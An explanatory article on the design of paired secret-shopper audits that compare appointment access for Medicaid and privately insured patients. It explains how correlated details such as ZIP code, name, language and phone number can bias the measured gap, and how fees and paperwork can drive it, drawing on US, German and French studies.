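# Separating insurance status from correlated patient details in paired audits of appointment scheduling

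## What does an insurance audit compare, and what can go wrong with the comparison?

An insurance audit is a field experiment on access to medical care. Researchers invent patients, have them ask real doctors' offices for appointments, and compare the answers given to patients with different insurance. The trait being tested is the payer, or whoever pays for the visit. In the United States, the payer can be a private insurer, a public programme or the patient. The public programme is most often Medicaid, which the states run for people with low incomes. A companion programme, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), covers many children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid.

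Federal law requires states to ensure that Medicaid patients have at least as much access to care as the general population in the same area. One way to check is to have callers pose as patients, in what researchers call secret-shopper, mystery-caller or simulated-patient studies. *Best Practices for Medicaid Secret Shopper Survey Implementation*, from the National Health Law Program, describes a 2024 federal rule that requires every state to conduct independent secret-shopper surveys each year, though the requirement does not take full effect until 2028.

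Openly surveying offices works badly because they tend to overstate their capacity for new patients and may not be candid about whether they take Medicaid, according to *Secret shopper studies*, a guide to the method. Records of real patients omit details that could affect scheduling. *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* covers 247,187 referrals and reports that the odds of getting a scheduled appointment were 0.80 times as high for Medicaid patients as for commercially insured patients, after adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity, language, education, income and other illnesses. Adjustment can account only for recorded details, and real Medicaid patients may also differ in how often they can phone or which hours they can leave work. In an audit, researchers invent the patients, so they can make two who are alike except for insurance.

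### How a paired audit works

A paired audit sends two requests to the same office, from two profiles that should differ in one trait. A profile is every fact the fictitious patient presents, including symptoms, age, insurance, name, voice and perhaps an address. The scheduler is the person or software that decides whether and when the patient gets an appointment.

The model case is *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (Bisgaier and Rhodes, 2011). It grew out of a class action that lawyers brought in 1992 on behalf of children with Medicaid in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The 2005 settlement required the state to pay for studies of access to dental and specialist care. *Limitations in Access to Dental and Medical Specialty Care* (Rhodes and Bisgaier, 2011), a policy brief, recounts this history and gives the pair-by-pair results.

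The first step is to sample offices. Bisgaier and Rhodes drew a random sample, stratified by type of clinic, and completed calls to 273 clinics in eight specialties. The list a team samples from strongly affects what it finds. In the companion audit of dentists, 41 practices had enrolled in the state's public dental programme and 44 had not. The enrolled practices turned away 31.7% of the publicly insured children and none of the privately insured ones, while the others turned away 93.2% of the publicly insured children and 9.1% of the privately insured ones. A team that had sampled only one of these groups would have reported a very different gap, even if it had made its calls correctly.

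The script used one clinical story for each specialty, serious enough that a delay would matter. Orthopaedic clinics heard about a 12-year-old whose emergency department X-ray had shown a possible fracture through the growth plate of the forearm. Neurology clinics heard about an 8-year-old who had had a first seizure the week before. The caller, a research assistant posing as the mother, said that a primary care doctor had referred the child. The story was the same in both calls, but the insurance was Medicaid–CHIP in one and Blue Cross Blue Shield, a private insurer, in the other.

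The same person made both calls to a clinic, one month apart, between January and May 2010. Using one caller keeps the voice, accent and manner constant. The month between calls makes a receptionist less likely to recognise the caller, but it also gives the clinic's calendar time to fill up or empty out. Later teams have randomised which insurance comes first, so that changes in the calendar affect both payers about equally. Callers used a random order for 477 physicians in the women's health audit that Healio's *New patient wait times in women’s health 44% longer with Medicaid* (2023) describes, and for 35 weight-loss surgery centres in *Weighed Down by Paperwork*, an audit from the summer of 2025.

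The last step is to record the outcomes, which are usually whether the scheduler offered an appointment and, if so, how many days the patient would have to wait. The dental callers cancelled every appointment after the call so that no invented child took a real child's place.

Paired audits call each office twice, rather than calling twice as many offices once each, because offices differ greatly. Some have no free slots for anybody, and if more Medicaid calls happened to go to those offices, the audit would show a gap that had nothing to do with Medicaid. Randomisation evens out differences between offices on average, while pairing removes them from each comparison. Muschol and Gissel (2021), in *COVID-19 pandemic and waiting times in outpatient specialist care in Germany*, list the use of both publicly and privately insured patients at every practice as one difference between their audit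 and earlier German ones. In 2019, their publicly insured callers faced a mean wait of 26.1 days, compared with 17.4 days for their privately insured callers.

### Reading the pairs

In Cook County, the clinics refused 66% of the Medicaid–CHIP callers (179 of 273) and 11% of the privately insured callers (29 of 273). These percentages don't show how each clinic treated its two callers, so the four counts below sort the clinics by their responses to both calls. The brief gives three of the counts, and the fourth follows by subtraction.

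| | Private caller got an appointment | Private caller did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicaid–CHIP caller got an appointment** | 89 | 5 |
| **Medicaid–CHIP caller did not** | 155 | 24 |

At 113 clinics (89 plus 24), both callers got the same answer. These clinics count in the denominator of the gap, but they give no evidence about which caller clinics favour. That evidence comes from the other 160. If the payer made no difference, a clinic that treated the two calls differently would be equally likely to favour either caller, and the 160 would split about 80 to 80, with a standard deviation of about six. They split 155 to 5, which is almost twelve standard deviations from an even split by McNemar's test, the standard name for this comparison. The gap is (155 − 5) / 273, or 55 percentage points.

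The five clinics with the opposite result help estimate how many of the 155 results were due to chance. Perhaps a specialist had gone on leave between the two calls, or a new receptionist had answered the phone. If such chance events affect both payers equally, they also explain about five of the 155 results, too few to change the finding.

Bisgaier and Rhodes report a relative risk of 6.2 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 8.8), which is the ratio of refusals (179 to 29). The ratio of appointments obtained in the same calls is 244 to 94, or 2.6. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compares a refusal ratio from one audit with an appointment ratio from another could wrongly conclude that the audits disagree.

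Comparing waits takes more care, because a wait can be measured only when a clinic offers an appointment. At the 89 clinics that accepted both callers, the publicly insured child waited 42 days on average and the privately insured child 20. The interval around that 22-day difference is wide, from 6.8 to 37.5 days. The difference also describes only the minority of clinics that were willing to see a Medicaid patient, and leaves out the 155 that offered an appointment only to the privately insured child.

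An audit of online booking has the same limitation. In *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access*, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer (2026) searched for specialist appointments in Berlin on Doctolib, a commercial booking platform. Most Germans have statutory health insurance, and about 11% have private insurance. Of 1,867 listings, they kept the 492 that showed at least one free slot to each kind of patient. The mean wait at these practices was 50.4 days for the statutory profile and 22.6 days for the private profile. The private slot was earlier at 283 practices, the statutory slot was earlier at 37, and the dates were identical at 172. The private profile also had more than twice as many practices to choose from, a difference that average waits at practices open to both profiles cannot measure.

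### How general is the gap?

Cook County in 2010 was one place with an unusual abundance of specialists. The broadest summary comes from Hsiang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Patients Have Greater Difficulty Scheduling Health Care Appointments*, who pooled 34 audits that had compared Medicaid with private insurance. Medicaid callers were 1.6 times less likely to obtain a primary care appointment and 3.3 times less likely to obtain a specialist one. (The comparable figure for Cook County is the 2.6 above, not the 6.2.)

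The literature search for the pooled analysis ended in January 2017, and no later pooled analysis of the same breadth appears to have replaced it. A more recent review, *Insurance Payor Status and Outcomes in Pediatric Sports-Related Injuries*, found delays for publicly insured children at every stage of care, but it covers only that one area of medicine. The gap also changes over time. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute of health economics, reported that in audits of primary care in ten states, the difference between private and Medicaid callers was nearly 27 percentage points in 2012–13 and 20 points in 2016. A single pooled ratio averages over such changes. Still, the direction of the gap seems consistent, and the gap seems larger for specialists than for primary care.

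### When more than the payer changes

All of this assumes that the two profiles differ in the payer and in nothing else. Suppose a team in Chicago writes two patients of the same age, with the same knee pain and the same referral, and fills in the remaining details so that each looks realistic:

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | Private insurer | Medicaid |
| **Name** | Claire Hoffman | Keisha Robinson |
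| **ZIP code** | 60614 (Lincoln Park) | 60621 (Englewood) |
| **Phone number** | Chicago area code | Out-of-state area code |

A clinic offers Ms Hoffman a visit next Tuesday and tells Ms Robinson, who has Medicaid, that it has no room for new patients. Medicaid may be the reason. Or the receptionist may have reacted to Ms Robinson's name, guessed from her ZIP code that she would have trouble getting to the clinic, or doubted that a reminder call would reach her out-of-state number. Any of these could produce the same two answers, so we can't identify the reason from the answers alone.

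The ZIP code, the name and the phone number are proxies here. A proxy is a detail that is correlated with the payer and can stand in for it. A profile in which one or more proxies change together with the payer is a bundled profile, and what it measures is the effect of the bundle. In the simplest case, where the effects just add up, the expected gap is

$$G = P + Z + N + T$$

with *P* for the payer, *Z* for the ZIP code, *N* for the name and *T* for the telephone number. The audit yields one number, *G*. There are four unknowns on the other side.

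Making more calls does not separate the effect of the payer from the effect of the proxies. Suppose 40% of offices accept only the first patient and 5% accept only the second, so that *G* is 35 points. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way with 250 offices, and about 0.7 with 25,000. In both audits, the 35 points could be a payer effect of 35 with proxies that do nothing, or a payer effect of 10 with 25 points from the name and the address. It could even be a payer effect of 45 that the proxies partly offset, if some clinics favour patients from poorer neighbourhoods. A larger sample reduces random error, but the error from the proxies has the same sign and size in every pair, because the same details accompany Medicaid every time. The larger audit is arguably more dangerous, since readers may mistake its narrow interval for certainty about the effect of insurance.

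An audit can separate the effect of insurance from that of correlated patient details by holding those details fixed while the payer changes, or by varying the payer and the details independently of one another, as a factorial design does. Randomising the order of the calls doesn't separate the effects, and neither does pooling many audits that share the same bundle of details.

By this standard, Bisgaier and Rhodes did well. For each clinic, one person read the same script and changed the insurance, although a single Blue Cross plan represented private coverage in general. Other audits give callers more patient details. *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market*, which tested plans from the state's insurance marketplace, gave callers a home address for each simulated patient along with the coverage. An address does not bias the comparison if it stays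 the same when the coverage changes.

In the Berlin audit, the two patients differed in sex and age as well as insurance. The statutory patient was a man of 42 and the private patient a woman of 36, because Kreuzenbeck and Angerer used real first-time user accounts. After collecting their data, they swapped the insurance between the two accounts and rechecked the first 20 listings in each specialty. If the man's sex or age had put his account at a disadvantage, the swap would have shifted that disadvantage to the privately insured patient and narrowed the gap. The earliest dates changed with the insurance every time.

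That is good evidence, and it took little work to collect. But the first 20 listings are not a random sample of the 492 practices, because the platform tended to place listings with early private appointments at the top. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer say that the check does not perfectly rule out an influence of sex or age.

The harm a bundle does also depends on what information the scheduler receives and uses. A receptionist hears the patient's name, accent and hesitation as well as the insurance, and can act on any of them without leaving a record. A booking rule, such as one that opens certain slots only to privately insured patients, responds only to the fields it reads. A no-show predictor is a statistical model that estimates the chance that a patient will miss an appointment, often to help the office decide where to double-book. It may use the patient's ZIP code even when it doesn't use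 the payer. A conversational agent, which is software that talks or writes with patients and books appointments for them, receives whatever the patient mentions, so every detail in the profile is a possible input.

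## How do ZIP code, name, language and phone number come to change along with the payer?

Auditors rarely mean to vary other patient details with the payer, but they tend to do so while trying to make two invented patients believable. In the United States, insurance is so closely tied to ethnicity and income that a typical Medicaid patient and a typical privately insured patient differ in many other ways. According to national figures cited in *Insurance Status, Language, and Access to Care* (Park, Dhillon and Pandya, 2024), private insurance covered 74.6% of non-Hispanic White and Asian people in 2020, but 48.6% of non-Hispanic Black people and 44.9% of Hispanic people. Among families with incomes above four times the poverty line, 91.1% of people had private insurance, while 87.4% of people below the poverty line had public insurance.

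Kelsey Rankin and colleagues, who wrote *Secret shopper studies* after publishing more than 20 such audits, tell callers to change only one variable between calls. They also suggest ways to make a patient more convincing, and mention a team that hired middle-aged Black men as callers to match the people who had recently gained insurance in the area. Unless the same men also make the calls for privately insured patients, the difference between payers may include the effects of race, age and sex.

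The payer gap here is the private callers' success rate minus the Medicaid callers' success rate, or the extra days that Medicaid callers wait. A detail widens the gap if it disadvantages the Medicaid profile and narrows it if it disadvantages the private profile. For several details, there is little evidence from doctors' offices, so the direction of the bias has to be inferred.

### ZIP code

An audit involves two ZIP codes, the office's and the patient's. When both callers phone the same office, its location can't bias the gap, but it does affect which offices the gap describes. For *Accessibility to Obstetric Care in South Florida Based on Insurance*, researchers took the ZIP codes with the most Medicaid enrollees in four counties and searched a ratings website for obstetricians within ten miles who had at least four stars. They called each office three times, once for Medicaid and once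 for each of two private insurers. These well-rated practices near many Medicaid patients may be more used to Medicaid than practices elsewhere.

The office's ZIP code becomes a proxy for the payer if each payer has its own list of offices, for instance because a team takes one list from a Medicaid directory and the other from a private insurer's. In *Can I find a doctor?*, an older study of 438 primary care physicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, appointments were available at 75.7% of practices in low-income ZIP codes, 81.3% in middle-income ones and 67.8% in high-income ones. Suppose a team had made all its Medicaid calls to the low-income areas and all its private calls to the high-income areas, and the payer made no difference. The Medicaid callers would still have come out about 8 points ahead, and a difference like that could also hide a real gap in favor of private insurance.

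Each patient needs a ZIP code because a receptionist may ask for an address when opening a record, and an online form may require one. A team that looks up where Medicaid enrollees live will probably give its Medicaid patient an address in a poorer ZIP code. A scheduler can use the address to estimate the patient's travel distance, guess how well off the neighbourhood is, and check whether the patient lives in the clinic's service area.

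A long journey would probably count against a patient, since the scheduler may doubt the patient will turn up. Whether the Medicaid patient has the longer journey depends on which offices the team calls. When Penn LDI mapped Philadelphia's primary care providers that took Medicaid in 2016, it found almost none in some census tracts and up to 69 per 1,000 Medicaid beneficiaries in others. Patients in the undersupplied tracts have to look for care farther from home. Schedulers at offices that accept Medicaid may therefore be used to patients traveling a long way, which would weaken the bias.

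Neighbourhood income could widen or narrow the gap. A private practice might take an address in a poor area as a sign that bills will go unpaid, while a community clinic might give the same patient priority.

A plan's service area limits which addresses a caller can plausibly give. In *Access challenges for patients with limited English proficiency*, Uscher-Pines, Kapinos and colleagues (2023) had callers in California name a Medicaid plan that applied in the clinic's county. If an invented address had put the patient in another county, an office could have refused because the plan and the address did not match. The audit would then have counted a mistake in the profile as a refusal of Medicaid.

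The best model for separating distance from neighbourhood income comes from an audit of employers. *Do Low-Wage Employers Discriminate Against Applicants with Long Commutes?* (Phillips, 2018) sent 2,260 fictional résumés to employers in Washington, DC, where poorer people also tend to live farther from jobs. For each job, Phillips chose four kinds of address: near and poor, near and affluent, far and poor, and far and affluent. Distant addresses received 14% fewer callbacks than nearby addresses in similarly affluent neighbourhoods. With distance held constant, affluence had a small effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Distance accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the near, affluent addresses and the far, poor ones, so if he had compared only those two groups, he could easily have attributed the whole difference to poverty.

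The 14% should not be applied to clinics, because a long commute can affect an employer every working day, while a clinic needs the patient to arrive only once. Auditors of clinics could still choose addresses in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to give both patients addresses in the same ZIP code, at about the same distance from the office. The street addresses should still differ, because two new patients from one household may attract attention. If the team can't find equivalent addresses, it can swap them at random between the payers. Suppose the private patient's chance of an appointment is *P* points higher because of the payer, and address A is worth *z* points more than address B. At offices where the private patient has address A, the expected gap is *P* + *z*. Where the private patient has address B, it is *P* − *z*. With half the offices in each group, the average is

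$$\frac{(P + z) + (P - z)}{2} = P$$

and the address drops out. The team doesn't need to know *z*, or even whether it is positive.

### Name

The name almost always changes within a pair, because two patients who call the same office need different names. This is harmless as long as neither payer consistently gets a particular kind of name. Bias appears when a team matches names to payers for realism, as in the Chicago example, where Claire Hoffman has private insurance and Keisha Robinson has Medicaid.

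A scheduler can infer sex, approximate age and ethnicity from a name, sometimes wrongly. In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, Wisniewski and Walker (2020) had seven callers request appointments at 804 offices. The offices gave Black and Hispanic callers later dates than White callers with the same insurance. An audit that gives Black or Hispanic names to its Medicaid patients and White names to its private patients will therefore probably overstate the effect of Medicaid on waits. The size of the error is hard to predict from this study, because a caller's voice can also suggest ethnicity and the study does not isolate the effect of the name. Using résumés, which avoid the effect of voice, Phillips found that a stereotypically Black name reduced callbacks about as much as living five to six miles farther from the job.

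Class is harder to control than ethnicity. Two names may both strike most people as White while only one suggests a family with money. Researchers can't rely on their own impressions when choosing names, because they may not share a background with the people who answer the phones.

A pretested name list deals with both problems. The team collects candidate names and asks people who resemble schedulers, but who don't work at the sampled offices, what ethnicity, age and income each name suggests. It keeps a group of names that draw similar answers, then randomly picks two for each office and randomly assigns them to the two patients. The team should test first names and surnames together, since the scheduler gets both. Birth records are a poor substitute for this test because an audit depends on who the scheduler thinks has a name, which may differ from who actually has it.

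Researchers who want to study class can state it in the script instead of relying on a name to suggest it. In *The effect of socioeconomic status on access to primary care*, callers in Toronto said they were either a bank employee who had been transferred to the city or a recipient of social assistance. Ontario has a single public insurer for all residents, so the payer was the same for both.

A name can affect only what happens after the scheduler learns it. In the study by Uscher-Pines and colleagues, callers gave a name only if asked. If an office turns down a Medicaid patient before asking for a name, the name can't be the reason, though the caller's voice still could be. Auditors can check this by noting when each detail came up in the call.

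### Language

Language usually changes along with the payer because of a reasonable decision about whom to study. *A qualitative mystery shopper study* (Melgoza, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 4.9 million people in Medicaid and CHIP have limited English, and Spanish is the most common language among them. A team that checks access for Medicaid patients therefore has good reason to make some calls in Spanish. The error is comparing those calls with calls made in English for patients with private insurance.

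Several audits have kept the insurance the same and changed the language, which gives us a fair idea of how large this error could be. Uscher-Pines and colleagues had callers pose as Medicaid patients who wanted medication for depression. In February and March 2023, callers phoned each sampled clinic once in English and once in Spanish within 14 days, in random order. At the 239 clinics where at least one caller reached a scheduler, 62% of the English callers obtained appointment details, compared with 41% of the Spanish callers. Schedulers hung up on 43 of the Spanish callers or told them that nobody at the clinic could speak Spanish, which did not happen to any English caller.

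The difference is about 22 points, and everyone had Medicaid. In the 2016 audits of primary care in ten states, the gap between private and Medicaid callers was 20 points. The clinics and specialties differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But a team that made its Medicaid calls in Spanish and its private calls in English could plausibly find a gap of that size even if the payer made no difference to any office.

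Melgoza and colleagues listened to live calls to primary care offices in the Los Angeles, Houston and New York areas in April 2024. All the callers said they had Medicaid managed care, in which a private company runs the coverage for the state. They obtained appointments in 31 of 66 English calls (47%) and 18 of 63 Spanish calls (29%). The team drew the offices separately for each language, however, and the mix of cities differed:

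| | English calls with an appointment | Spanish calls with an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** | 17 of 34 (50%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| **Houston** | 5 of 15 (33%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| **New York** | 9 of 17 (53%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Houston had the lowest success rate in English and accounted for a large share of the Spanish calls. If we give each city the same weight in both languages, based on its share of all calls, the gap between English and Spanish falls from 18 points to 16, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 33. The city mix explains little of the gap, but there are too few calls to say much about how large the gap is. The study was qualitative, and the researchers stopped listening when they no longer heard anything new. The study adds an account of how Spanish calls fail. Spanish-speaking callers got more transfers, more requests to call back later and more hang-ups. One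 receptionist hung up as soon as the caller asked whether anybody spoke Spanish.

The largest differences between languages come from two linked audits of cancer care. For *Hidden Disparities* (2023), callers who spoke English, Spanish or Mandarin phoned the general information lines of 144 hospitals in 12 states about colon, lung or thyroid cancer. Hospital staff gave a clinic's number or a transfer to 93.5% of the English callers, 37.7% of the Spanish callers and 27.5% of the Mandarin callers. For *Access to New Clinic Appointments for Patients With Cancer* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), callers then phoned the clinic numbers that the hospitals had provided. They obtained a date or scheduling instructions in 61.4% of 399 English calls, 36.4% of 302 Spanish calls and 19.0% of 284 Mandarin calls. If a clinic asked about insurance, every caller named one of the state's two most common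 preferred provider plans, so the payer did not vary with language.

Language barriers ended 291 of the 586 Spanish and Mandarin calls to the clinics, and many of these failures had nothing to do with a scheduler's opinion of the patient. In 110 of them, an automated menu asked for input without giving instructions in the caller's language, and the line disconnected. Real patients report similar trouble. In *Experiences of Latinos with limited English proficiency with patient registration systems*, one person says his wife finds it hard to book by phone because she speaks little English.

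Park and colleagues appear to contradict this. They tried to reach 50 sports medicine surgeons' offices in California, requesting an appointment for a relative with a torn knee ligament, and varied both the patient's insurance and the patient's language. Of the 42 offices in the analysis, 31 offered an appointment to the privately insured patient and 8 to the publicly insured one. The patient's language made no difference to whether an office offered an appointment. But one medical student made all the calls in English, so receptionists could learn that a patient spoke Spanish without having to understand Spanish themselves. The simplest way to reconcile the results is that patients are kept from appointments mainly when caller and receptionist can't understand each other, and that knowing the patient's language matters much less. This explanation is reasonable but not firmly established,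 because the analysis covered only 42 offices in one state.

Language seems to affect waits much less than it affects access. Uscher-Pines and colleagues found mean waits of 37.6 days in English and 33.7 in Spanish, a difference that chance could easily explain, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference among the 130 calls that produced a date. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed to get through. The clinics that gave a date to a Spanish speaker may also be unusually well organised.

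To hold language constant, the team should make both calls to an office in the same language. If it wants results for Spanish speakers, it should make both the Medicaid and the private-insurance calls in Spanish. It should count calls that end at a menu or a language barrier separately from refusals, because a call that ends before insurance comes up can't show how the office treats Medicaid patients.

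### Phone number

Phone numbers are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the script. A caller may use a personal phone, or a research firm may call from another state. If one person makes the Medicaid calls and another makes the private insurance calls, each using their own phone, the number changes with the payer. No one seems to have measured the effect of the caller's number on medical appointments.

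Schedulers can see from the area code whether a number is local. An out-of-state number might suggest a patient who has just moved, a sales call or someone who will be hard to reach. If the Medicaid caller has the out-of-state number, the gap between payers will probably widen. The best remedy is to get two unused local numbers and assign them to the payers at random for each office. A cheaper alternative is to explain the number in both scripts. In *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, a German audit from 2006, callers explained a referral from a distant doctor by saying they had recently moved, which also works as an explanation for a distant area code.

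Rankin and colleagues advise callers to block their numbers as a privacy precaution. If callers do this for only one payer, the number becomes another proxy for insurance status. If they do it for both, the number no longer distinguishes the payers, but the measured gap between them can still be wrong.

First, some offices reject calls with blocked caller ID. Suppose 80% of offices would accept the private patient and 40% the Medicaid patient, a gap of 40 points. If a tenth of offices of every kind reject these calls and the team records them as failures, the rates fall to 72% and 36%, and the gap shrinks to 36 points.

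Second, schedulers may react differently to a missing number depending on the payer. A receptionist might book a private patient without a number but want one from a Medicaid patient, because she expects Medicaid patients to miss more visits. If blocking the number lowers the booking rate by 2 points for private patients and 12 for Medicaid patients, a 40-point gap becomes 50. The larger gap is a real difference in treatment, but it applies to patients who hide their numbers, and most patients presumably don't. A blocked number leaves the payer gap unchanged only if both profiles use it and it lowers their booking rates by the same number of points.

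In the audit of urgent care centres that *Secret shopper studies* presents as a case study, several centres did not accept calls from a blocked number, and the team used a different phone for the second call. This was sensible, but if the same payer always came second, the phone would have changed along with the payer. Using visible numbers for both patients from the start would avoid this problem.

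Blocking the caller's number also works poorly with voicemail. In one transcript from Melgoza and colleagues, the office uses a recorded message to request the patient's name, date of birth and phone number. A caller who leaves a message has to give a number that someone will answer, so the office may learn the number despite the block. Each profile therefore needs its own voicemail box, with a greeting that fits the patient.

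If callers reuse a phone number, an office's phone system or scheduling software may connect it with earlier calls. A receptionist who sees the same number twice in two weeks, with a new name and new insurance, may become suspicious. If the two profiles also share a surname or date of birth, the scheduler may find the earlier patient's record and ask why the insurance has changed. Both mistakes are likely to hurt whichever patient calls second. Reuse therefore widens the gap between Medicaid and private patients if the Medicaid patient always calls second, and narrows it if the private patient always does. The risk is greatest at large groups with a central call line, where one operator may answer for several offices in the sample.

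### Caller, order, weekday and hour

A team can't literally follow the advice to change only one variable between phone calls, because the second call comes later and a different receptionist often answers it. But the team can make sure that none of these differences consistently follows the payer.

The caller is the easiest detail to control. Park and colleagues had one person make all four calls to each office, and Bisgaier and Rhodes had one person make both of theirs. However, each extra call makes it more likely that staff will recognize the caller. Uscher-Pines and colleagues used different callers for the English and Spanish calls to a clinic, so part of the gap they found between languages could in principle come from differences between the callers. When a study uses several callers, each should make about as many private-insurance calls as Medicaid calls.

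Rankin and colleagues recommend waiting more than 14 days between calls to the same office and making the second call on a different weekday, at a different time. This is meant to avoid suspicion and to keep one staff member's response from deciding both results. They also warn against central phone lines. If an operator notices the repeated calls, their callers apologise and explain that they are contacting several offices for information.

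This advice helps avoid detection, but it can introduce the bias that the one-variable rule is meant to prevent. If every private-insurance call comes first, on a Monday morning, and every Medicaid call follows two weeks later on a Friday afternoon, the payer changes together with the date, the weekday, the hour and probably the receptionist. Transcripts from Melgoza and colleagues show that the hour can matter. One office told a Spanish-speaking caller to try again after 1 p.m., and another had Spanish speakers only at night.

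Rankin and colleagues mention software that generates a random list of calls, but they don't ask teams to randomise which payer goes first. Some audits already randomise the order, which works the same way as swapping addresses. If the next free appointment moves three days further away between the two calls, a Medicaid patient who always calls second appears to wait three days too long. When Medicaid goes second at half the offices and first at the other half, the three days cancel out on average. The team should also draw the two weekdays and hours at random before deciding which payer gets which. Calling at different times still adds noise, because a different receptionist may answer.

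Randomizing the order of the calls doesn't correct for an office recognizing the caller. Once a caller has admitted to contacting several offices, the office no longer sees the second patient as an ordinary patient. The team should mark such pairs and report the gap with and without them.

Two other designs avoid the delay. For *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, researchers called each practice once and chose the payer at random, partly because a repeated script might attract attention. This removes any effect of order or recognition but loses the precision of pairing. Online booking allows pairing without the delay, since there is no receptionist to notice a repeated request. In Berlin, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer checked the public and private profiles for each specialty online within one day.

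### A checklist for the paired profiles

The table assumes the usual mistake of giving the Medicaid profile the detail that is more common among poorer patients. "Wider" means the audit overstates the disadvantage of having Medicaid. "Measured" marks directions supported by audits of medical appointments, and "reasoned" marks the rest.

| Detail | How it comes to follow the payer | Likely effect on the payer gap | Remedy |
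|---|---|---|---|
| **Office's ZIP code** | Each payer has its own list of offices | Either direction (reasoned) | Call the same offices for both payers |
| **Patient's distance** | Medicaid patient lives farther from the office | Wider (reasoned; measured only for employers) | Match the distance to each office |
| **Neighbourhood income** | Medicaid patient gets a poorer address | Either direction (reasoned) | Use one ZIP code, or swap addresses at random |
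| **Service area** | Medicaid patient's address is outside the clinic's or plan's area | Wider (reasoned) | Check both addresses before calling |
| **Name** | Team chooses names to suit the payer | Wider for waits (measured for callers' ethnicity, not for names alone) | Draw from a pretested list and assign at random |
| **Language** | Medicaid calls are in Spanish and private calls in English | Wider for appointments (measured); no clear effect on waits | Use the same language, or both languages for both payers |
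| **Area code** | Medicaid caller has an out-of-state phone | Wider (reasoned) | Assign two local numbers at random |
| **Blocked number** | Only the Medicaid calls are blocked | Wider (reasoned) | Show a number in both calls |
| **Reused number or matching record** | Medicaid patient always calls second | Wider (reasoned) | Use new numbers and birth dates, and randomise the order |
| **Caller** | Different people call for each payer | Either direction (reasoned) | Have each caller represent both payers |
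| **Order** | Medicaid patient always calls second | Wider for waits if calendars are filling up (reasoned) | Randomise which payer goes first |
| **Weekday and hour** | Each payer has its own calling shift | Either direction (reasoned) | Draw both times at random before assigning the payer |

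## Is the audit varying the payer, the plan, the fee or the paperwork?

Even if a team follows the whole checklist and the calls differ only in insurance, naming Medicaid instead of a private insurer changes several things for the office. Medicaid usually pays less for the same visit. The office may not belong to the plan's network, the group of doctors who have agreed to treat its members. The claim may take more work or never be paid. The receptionist may also infer that the patient is poor, in worse health or likely to miss the appointment.

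The fee and the paperwork partly overlap. *Accessibility to Obstetric Care in South Florida Based on Insurance* cites figures from Gottlieb and colleagues (2018) showing that payers challenged 17.5% of claims under traditional Medicaid and 13.5% under Medicaid managed care, compared with 6% under private insurance. An office that expects to argue over about one in six traditional Medicaid claims will treat Medicaid's fee as lower than the official one.

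A team can separate the effect of ZIP code from that of the payer by keeping the address the same and changing the payer. But it can't invent a Medicaid patient whose plan pays private rates, because the office would know that no such plan exists. Fees, networks and paperwork are part of having a particular insurance, so an audit can validly measure their joint effect. This is the payer effect with proxies fixed, meaning the change in treatment when only the payer changes and every listed proxy stays the same.

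A state can narrow the gap by paying more if low fees cause it, but if paperwork is the cause, the state could spend a great deal on fees and see little change. The gap could also come from beliefs about income and health, which are guesses about the patient rather than terms of the insurance. An ordinary paired audit can't separate these explanations, but a few teams have found settings where some of the components change and others don't.

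### Two public plans for people with low incomes

Until 2019, France had two programmes that helped people pay the part of a medical bill that basic public insurance does not cover. CMU-C covered that part free of charge for a single person living on less than €746 a month. ACS helped people with incomes between that limit and €1,007 a month pay for a supplementary policy. Under both, doctors had to bill the insurers instead of the patient and could not charge more than the standard fee.

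Chareyron, L'Horty and Petit (2019), in *Les refus de soins discriminatoires*, tested both programmes at 1,513 dental, gynaecology and psychiatry practices drawn at random from a national directory. Three fictitious women phoned each practice over two days, making about 4,500 requests. The reference patient had a French name and mentioned no assistance. The second woman also had a French name, but told half the practices she had CMU-C and the other half she had ACS. The third had a West African name and mentioned assistance at about half the practices, naming the same programme the second woman had named there.

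The reference patient, who had a French name and no assistance, got an appointment in 70% of cases, compared with 58% for the French-named woman with assistance. For the women with African names, the rates were 70% without assistance and 57% with it. Assistance therefore lowered the rate by about the same amount for both kinds of name (12 and 13 percentage points), so the team had not mistaken an effect of the name for an effect of the coverage.

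Comparing the two programmes is more informative. After adjusting for specialty, the timing of the call and who answered, Chareyron and colleagues found that CMU-C lowered the chance of an appointment by 8.5 percentage points and ACS by 13.4. If doctors were mainly avoiding poor patients, CMU-C patients should have fared worse, because they have less money. The journal version of the study, *Cream skimming and discrimination in access to medical care* (Chareyron, L'Horty and Petit, 2023), attributes the difference largely to unfamiliarity. Fewer doctors knew ACS well, and doctors expect more administrative work from a programme they don't know.

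The reasons practices gave offer some support for the paperwork explanation. Among those that refused the woman with assistance but accepted the reference patient, 12.3% said they didn't know the programme and would have to look into it, and 7.7% said they didn't bill insurers directly or lacked the equipment to read the patient's card. But 34% said only that they didn't take CMU-C or ACS, which could reflect any of the explanations. Another 17.9% said they were not accepting new patients, although they accepted the reference patient, who was also new, so the reasons offices give are weak evidence of their motives.

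The penalty was also larger when the doctor answered the phone than when a secretary did (for CMU-C, 16.5 points against 6.8). Chareyron and colleagues conclude that refusals reflect the doctor's own choice. But the result fits the paperwork explanation just as well, since a doctor who answers the phone may have nobody else to do the paperwork.

The reference patient always called last, a design flaw that affects the 12-point gap. A secretary who had just taken two similar calls might have grown suspicious of the third, which would have made the gap look too small. CMU-C and ACS took the same places in the sequence, so any such effect should cancel when we compare the two programmes.

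In November 2019, France merged the two programmes into the Complémentaire santé solidaire (CSS). IPP, a French public policy institute, ran a new test between March and September 2022 and reached 3,086 doctors three times each. Patients with CSS got appointments at the same rate as reference patients.

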